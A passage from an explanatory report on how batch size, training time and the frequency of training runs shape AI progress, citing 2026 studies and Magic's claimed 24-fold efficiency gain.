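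Repeated data makes the problem worse. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with many passes over only a billion tokens. The best batch size for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 64 sequences, while public recipes for models of similar scale use 512 to 2,048. Cutting the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977, probably because noisier updates helped prevent the model from memorising its data.

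Small batches require many updates in a row. Min's fitted curves suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to approach its best loss. Extra GPUs can make each update faster, but even with a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer GPUs could give a better model than a large batch on more GPUs. Beam's training was far from these conditions because it made only 1.7 passes over its data on average, but a laboratory that ran short of good text might have longer training runs even if it bought more chips.

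*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) is about whether larger batches can shorten reinforcement learning on a fixed set of chips. The time to reach a target score is the number of attempts the model needs divided by the number it completes per hour. A larger batch can raise the hourly rate, because generating many attempts together uses the chips better, but the model may then need more attempts. If doubling the batch raised the rate by 50% and the number of attempts needed by 30%, the run would be 13% shorter. If the model needed 60% more attempts instead, the run would be longer.

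Laboratories also have to consider time when choosing methods. In Microsoft AI's comparison of expert layouts, one alternative was 3% more compute-efficient than the company's own design, so it would have ranked higher on a ladder that measured only FLOP. But on the company's existing system, its own design could reach the same loss in 82% of the alternative's training time.

### Does a shorter delay mean bigger jumps?

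Skipping rungs would make the public jump larger only for an enormous discovery. For example, the 1,000× idea in the earlier table would arrive all at once instead of in three tenfold steps.

Test models can also be useful to people outside the laboratory without advancing the frontier. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, that were both steps in Arcee's scaling ladder and open models for immediate use. Outsiders who study such models may learn about a new design before the largest version exists. A laboratory that needed only one tiny test would have no intermediate models to release, and its own safety staff would have less to examine.

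More frequent training runs would have the opposite effect, because each would contain fewer new ideas. If methods become three times as efficient each year and every new idea goes into the next run, the gain from methods in each new model would be:

| Time between runs | Gain from methods per model |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.0× |
| 6 months | 1.7× |
| 3 months | 1.3× |
| 1 month | 1.1× |

But faster testing doesn't by itself make runs more frequent. If the laboratory in the opening schedule still started one big run a year, each run could include ideas that were 14 weeks newer but would normally still contain a year's worth. Only the first run after the change would contain more. It would have the usual year of ideas plus the 14 weeks' worth that would previously have missed it, so its gain from methods would be about 4 instead of 3, even though the pace of discovery hadn't changed.

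Steps between runs can be large even when runs are frequent. Magic trained its fourth full-scale version in July 2026 and its fifth in September, and says the fifth was 24 times as compute-efficient. The fifth used slightly less compute than the fourth, so the improvement came entirely from better methods and data. Magic attributes its overall progress to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. These are the company's own measurements of a model it hasn't released, and its tests emphasise the subjects it cares about most, such as programming and AI research. If the figure is even roughly right, the improvements a small team combined in about two months exceeded two years of progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate.
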